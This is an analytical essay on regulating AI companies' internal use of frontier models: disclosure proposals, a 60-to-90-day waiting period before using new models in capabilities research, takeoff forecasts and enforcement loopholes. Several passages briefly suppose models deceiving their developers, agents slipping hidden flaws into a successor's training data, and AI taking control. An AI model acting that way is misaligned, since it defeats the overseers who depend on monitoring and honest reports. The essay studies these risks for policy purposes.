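In January 2026, Kwon and Casper reviewed the two state laws, the EU rules and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that all four had unclear scope, relied on checks designed for products that stay the same, and left regulators dependent on what companies chose to tell them.

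Both state laws require a company to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. As use of Claude Opus 4.6 snapshots spread through Anthropic, there may have been no particular day on which it became extensive. A company could in good faith choose a late date, and its review would then come after the weeks that matter most for self-improvement, when a small team was already using the model to build its successor.

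The federal proposal would make developers hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would ban them from deploying a model if they refused. But it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that kept its model internal.

One-off checks are a problem because an internal model can keep changing afterwards. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes its assessment in January. The company then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company has had no duty to report any of the changes if it considered each one too small to matter. Staff can also make several variants of one model for different jobs, and each variant then develops separately.

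Both states let the company define when a model is "substantially modified". The EU code is somewhat better, because access to new tools or more computing power can trigger an update to the Model Report. But the company still decides whether the change has seriously weakened its earlier argument that the model was safe.

A three-month reporting schedule is also slow compared with the self-improvement loop. If staff get a model at a random point in the quarter, the next summary is on average six and a half weeks away. A cycle that only adds post-training can take a few weeks, so one summary could cover more than one cycle.

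Regulators also have trouble checking what they receive. The state laws require summaries but not the underlying test results, and an agency can't request documents about a model it doesn't know exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

### What researchers want companies to report

Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of disclosures in April 2026 to fill in what the laws leave open. Several items would help someone trying to measure the loop:

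- how each internal model is related to the company's public ones
- how it scores on benchmarks of AI research and programming
- what share of the company's internal AI use runs on internal models
- which tasks the models do, and whether they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days

Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies won't welcome their whole list of disclosures, so they prioritise four. They want companies to explain which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, what safeguards they have, and broadly how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models. Companies should also report what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer this to a section in each system card, which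 could miss research that didn't contribute to the model being launched.

They also considered asking how long each model had been in internal use, but decided this was less important than its tasks, autonomy and monitoring. That is reasonable if the aim is safety, since a badly monitored agent can do damage on its first day. But the start date should be a high priority for measuring the speed of research, because without it an outsider can't tell whether two reported improvements came one month apart or six.

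A proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy comes closer to providing the date when internal use began. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single standard for risk reports that would satisfy California, New York and the EU code. A company would write a report whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, so the report's date would show approximately when that use began. The report would argue that the model was safe to use. Regulators would see more than the public, particularly about the risk of employees misusing a model. The company would still decide what counted as "substantially more capable", so a series of small upgrades could go unreported.

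A written report is reliable only if the company is honest, and Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify one. Giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's would help, because they could see which model staff were using and notice when it changed. Such arrangements already exist on a small scale. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

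Four companies gave METR access to their internal models in the spring of 2026. Pistillo quotes METR's finding that the internal frontier was on average about two months ahead of the public one. This average is useful to outsiders and doesn't reveal any one company's schedule. But the companies took part voluntarily, and a company can insist on redactions, as Anthropic did with METR's later assessment.

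### Would disclosure help rivals?

Companies object that disclosing details of their internal work would help competitors. Charnock and colleagues take this objection seriously. News of a training run long before the model's launch is valuable business information, and a company that learns a rival has moved much of its computing power to internal research may feel it has to do the same. They suggest publishing general summaries, delaying sensitive details, and giving the rest to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

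On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. Anthropic refused on December 4. Its UK head wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the redacted material could help rivals, the reason Anthropic had already given for redacting it. White said the company was still weighing this risk against the need for others to verify METR's work.

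Byrne replied the same day in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

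Byrne's distinction between publishing and sharing answers most of Anthropic's objection, because rivals learn nothing from a report that only the committee reads. The report could still leak, and a description of better training methods can't be made secret again. Anthropic could therefore reasonably ask for strict conditions, such as letting members read the report without keeping a copy, but the risk of a leak isn't a reason to refuse to share it.

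### The facts that would help most

Outsiders can follow the self-improvement loop without knowing Anthropic's training methods. The most useful facts would be the date researchers first used each new model, the date most staff got it, and its score on an index that all companies share. These facts show how fast a company is progressing but reveal very little about its methods. Anthropic has already let METR publish a chart of its internal snapshots' scores and the dates most staff got them, which suggests that the company does not consider this information too dangerous to release.

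Companies could raise their scores on a common index by choosing favourable test settings, so it would be better if one independent evaluator ran the same tests at every company.

Two more items on Charnock and colleagues' list would make the scores easier to interpret. One is whether a model comes from a new pretraining run or from further training of an older model, because the two take very different amounts of time. The other is the share of internal AI use that runs on unreleased models, since staff can have access to a model without relying on it.

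Companies could publish all this after a short delay. If a model launches six to fifteen weeks after staff get it, and the company publishes 30 days after staff get it, outsiders would still hear about the model roughly two to eleven weeks before launch. With a 90-day delay, they would often hear about it after launch, but they would still learn about models the company never releases.

If companies disclosed dates and scores, outsiders could calculate the speed of internal progress without guessing how long models are held before release. They would still need someone inside the company to work out how much of that speed came from AI.

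## What would a compulsory wait before internal use change?

Making companies wait before they use a new model in their own research would slow AI self-improvement somewhat. In one forecast, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by about four months. Disclosure would help outsiders follow self-improvement without slowing it.

### What Amodei proposed, and what starts the clock

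In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a federal law on frontier AI. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators embedded in each company, and it would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's proposal for this speed limit. Companies would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei thinks models may soon be able to build their successors without human intervention or understanding, and he wants to prevent that. He doesn't want to ban all AI help with research, since companies have used models for years for routine work such as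 writing code to filter data.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it may get longer.

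The 14 days begin when training ends, and the wording leaves it unclear whether staff may use checkpoints before then. Companies do use them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. On the most literal reading, staff could do research with a checkpoint until training finished, stop for two weeks and then resume. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend this, but if a law used the same wording, a company could keep adding a little post-training and claim that the model was unfinished. The passage on the legal version gives no starting point for the wait.

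Both versions restrict only capabilities research. During the wait, staff could still use the model for safety research or office work. Anthropic could also sell it, but that is unlikely for now because the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers against misuse.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal from earlier in November, would apply a wait to each checkpoint. Companies would send an auditor a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint that identifies its exact weights. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The company could keep training the model in the meantime, but each newer checkpoint would need its own wait.

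### Why a wait costs less than its length

In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model during the wait, so they would lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. In the earlier example, where the new model raises uplift from 1.8 to 2.0, a 60-day wait delays research by six days, the same amount that early access saved, and a 14-day wait delays it by about a day and a half. If all research stopped instead, each turn of the loop would take up to 60 days longer.

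The losses build up over several generations, because each late model also delays the models that it helps to build. A simple calculation shows how. Let A(t) be the research ability of the best trained model, and suppose that AI does all the research. Without a wait, ability grows at a rate proportional to itself:

A′(t) = k × A(t)

With a wait of w days, researchers use the best model from w days ago:

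A′(t) = k × A(t − w)

Ability still grows exponentially, but the growth rate falls from k to λ, where

λ = k × e^(−λw)

The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ λ. The table gives it for loops that would run at three different speeds without a wait.

| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 189 days | 218 days | 235 days |
| 60 days | 69 days | 94 days | 107 days |
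| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days | 72 days |

A 60-day wait hardly affects the growth rate of the slowest of these loops but halves that of the fastest. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison fits because the wait slows growth most when the loop is about to run away. However, the wait adds a similar number of days to each doubling at every speed, between 30 and 38.

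This calculation exaggerates the effect at present, because people still do much of the research and computing power limits how fast it can go.

### What a detailed forecast shows

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which forecasts how fast AI improves as it does more of the research itself. The model takes the growth of computing power as given and assumes that AI gets steadily better at "research taste", the judgement needed to choose and interpret experiments.

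Gould and Bostock added a gap between the training of a model and its first use in AI research. Until the gap is over, research continues with the best model already in use. They then measured how much later superintelligence arrives:

- with a 60-day wait, 126 days later
- with a 14-day wait, 37 days later

Both delays are longer than a single wait because every new model has to wait. They are still short because the model already in use is only slightly behind the new one, as Gould and Bostock explain.

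The simple calculation gives similar results. In a loop that doubles every 60 days, the two waits would add 34 and 9 days to each doubling, or 136 and 36 days over four doublings. We have to choose the number of doublings to fit, but four fits both results.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports its own estimates for two earlier milestones:

| Wait | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
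|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | No separate figure | No separate figure | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | No figure |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock. Their results agree well with Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions.

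In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used it to work on alignment. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year. Between the 14-day and 60-day waits, each extra day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, and probably longer, because each extra day adds less delay than the one before. The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule closer to this, under which only AI trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research.

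### What the forecast depends on

Lifland assumes the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. This is the most doubtful assumption, and Lifland calls it generous. Amodei's law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so companies could use smaller upgrades immediately. If those upgrades accounted for most of the progress, the delay could be much shorter than four months.

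The effect of a wait also depends on when it begins. Lifland's estimates are for a wait that begins in January 2027, and the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is July 2027. On that forecast, a law that took a year to pass would come after most of the progress it was meant to slow.

The forecast could also be far off. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a variant in which AI improves much more slowly at judging whether an experimental result has real value. This one change moves the same milestone from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month shift that is five times the delay from a 60-day wait. But the wait might still delay the milestone by a similar number of days in a slower takeoff, as it does in the simple calculation.

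A longer wait would lengthen the delay, and so would bigger steps between models, because researchers would lose more by staying with the old model. A rule that stopped the company from training its next model during the wait would also lengthen it. annawang rejected such a rule because companies would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because they would keep finding better methods in the meantime, so the next model would make a bigger jump.

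Anthropic is about to run something like this experiment. Besides the 14-day wait, it has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because research continues during the postponement, so six weeks may matter a lot for which company is ahead without much affecting when the technology arrives.

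A wait also gives a company time to test the model, a benefit the forecasts leave out. Two weeks would allow a much better review than the 24 hours Anthropic spent on Mythos Preview before making it available to staff generally. Even two weeks may be too short to find some problems. annawang expects more capable models to have faults that take longer to find, for instance in large groups of agents or in very long tasks.

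### Tying research to public release

Two other proposals would tie research use to public release. Brinton's would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would also require a model to be public for at least 90 days before a company uses it to build its successor. He would let companies take the time they need to make a model safe before release, and would accept a public version with more safeguards than the internal one. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable was also available to the public.

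*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog, argues against holding models back from the public unless companies also delay development and internal use.

The next table applies each rule to Mythos Preview, assuming research use began on February 24 and Claude Fable 5 counts as its public version. The last column uses the earlier estimate that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's researchers at most 1.36 times as fast.

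| Rule | Earliest use in capabilities research | Wait | Researchers' time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | February 24 | None | None |
| Anthropic's 14 days | March 10 | 14 days | 4 days |
| Amodei, 60 days | April 25 | 60 days | 16 days |
| Amodei, 90 days | May 25 | 90 days | 24 days |
| Brinton | June 9 | 105 days | 28 days |
| Patel | September 7 | 195 days | 52 days |

The dates for the first three waits are the earliest possible, because the February version was an early one and the wait would start only when training ended. Patel's date could be 19 days later if the period when the government had Fable 5 withdrawn didn't count. The estimate of time lost under his rule is probably too high, since researchers could have switched to other public models.

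Amodei's rule shortens or removes researchers' head start over the public without changing when the public gets a model. With release lags of six to fifteen weeks, a 60-day wait would leave researchers between 45 days ahead of the public and 18 days behind it. Brinton's rule removes the head start, and Patel's puts researchers at least 90 days behind.

Under the two release rules, delaying a launch by a day would also delay the new model's use in research by a day. Companies would therefore have a reason to launch sooner, which might shorten the release lag but could also make them rush safety work. Anthropic's current pause on releases would also keep it from using its newest models in capabilities research until it had fixed its classifiers.

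In the earlier example of a four-month turn and a two-month release lag, Brinton's rule would add about six days to a turn. Patel's rule would keep a new model out of research for five months, which is longer than a turn, so researchers would always be one or two generations behind the company's best model.

Under either release rule, the public would have access to some version of every model that was helping to build the next one. Brinton gives this transparency as a main reason for his rule, and Patel hopes it would alert the public and governments to how fast AI is improving. A waiting period alone would not give the public this access. But to enforce the wait, a regulator would have to record when training ended and when research use began, dates that current disclosure rules leave out.

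### Is a model that is unsafe to sell also unsafe for research?

Patel argues that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he doesn't trust them to catch a group of agents putting hidden flaws into the next model's training data.

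This is convincing for models that may deceive their developers, but less so for misuse, which a company can prevent much more easily among its own staff than among anonymous customers. Patel's rule partly accounts for this difference, because the public version can refuse dangerous requests.

Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use them for their own self-improvement while American companies waited. Such refusals would also prevent outsiders from testing the ability that matters most for the speed of AI self-improvement. Fable 5 already sends some requests about AI development to an older model. Giving independent evaluators a version without these limits would solve most of this problem.

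### The critics and the case for acting alone

Häggström considers the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that nothing happens during each wait. Even then, the commitment would delay that point by only 84 days (6 × 14). Gould and Bostock's figure is 37 days, less than half as long, because research continues during the waits in their model.

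Häggström's main objection is moral. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, but he won't adopt that wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do, and he wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the shorter wait as a sign of commercial pressure.

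If Mythos Preview is typical, a 60-day wait sets researchers back about 16 days per model. A company that can postpone pretraining by six weeks can probably accept that delay. This weakens the usual objection that a company that waits alone will fall behind and a less careful one will take its place, at least for the next model or two. Over a whole takeoff, the delay might grow to four months, which is roughly the gap between the leading companies. Anthropic could therefore adopt the longer wait now and reconsider if competitors refused to follow. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors feared the plan.

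In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the strategy behind the proposal. Amodei believes that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also encourages competitors to race to superintelligence, and that even its best practices fall far short of what is needed. He adds that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

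Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. The waiting period is a reasonable test of his theory of how good practices spread. If other companies adopt their own waits in the next few months, the theory will look more plausible. If none do, Anthropic will have slowed itself by a few days per model and the industry by even less.

Lifland is the most favourable of the three. He thinks the 14-day wait would have a real effect and give companies useful practice, but he wants a longer legal wait. He also sees more promise than Amodei does in capping the computing power used for AI research, which would limit the number of experiments even if researchers already had the best model. The two disagree more about how long it would take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. On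 this view, a waiting period can only be a first step. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a deal with China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### Enforcing the wait

A regulator would need to know which model each research agent was running on. Company records can show this, and outside evaluators could check those records. Amodei's plan includes such evaluators, with roughly the access of an employee. In his September essay, he called them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic has begun working with some.

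Judging what the model was being used for would be harder. An engineer might use a new model to repair the software that manages the company's chips, which serves safety and capabilities research alike. A method for finding deception in a model's reasoning might also help researchers train a better reasoner. annawang's rule avoids most disputes over purpose by banning everything except safety testing. But it prevents low-stakes internal use, such as office work under close monitoring, which could reveal problems before the model is used on its successor's code.

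Companies could also evade the rule by labelling a large improvement as a series of small upgrades. Suppose the law covers any model at least 3 points better than the one before it, and a company makes a series of 1-point upgrades. No single upgrade would trigger a wait, however many the company made. annawang would instead compare each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so the third upgrade would be covered. The rule would then cover the whole model family, and a company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. This closes the most obvious loophole, but someone still has to decide how to measure capability, and a company could make a model score badly on the chosen tests.

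A company could also get around the wait through distillation, by using a new model's answers to train an older one that had already completed its wait, then doing research with the improved older model. Amodei's wording seems to forbid this, at least if the older model counts as a frontier model, because the new model would be making the older one more capable. To enforce the ban, evaluators would have to check where training data came from as well as which models staff were using.

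Waiting may also be dangerous in some emergencies. If a model was already causing damage and the company had just trained a corrected version that could stop it, annawang would let the auditor approve early use of that one checkpoint for that one purpose.

### Foreign competitors

An American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants tighter export controls on chips alongside the new rules. Mowshowitz criticizes much else in the essay but agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Brinton thinks his release rule would preserve the American lead.

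Whether they are right depends on how the lead compares with the delay. If American companies were eight months ahead, a four-month delay would leave them ahead. If they were three months ahead, they would fall behind unless export controls or a lack of American models to copy slowed Chinese developers too. A one-year delay would probably require a wait of six months or more, which is much harder to reconcile with a lead of a few months.

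For this reason, Lifland thinks that a slowdown long enough to make AI safe would need an agreement with China. Amodei also wants international coordination, as the third step of his September plan. The two governments have made a small start on it with a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Verifying a waiting period would take much more than a hotline, because each country would need to know what the other's companies were doing with models they used only internally.
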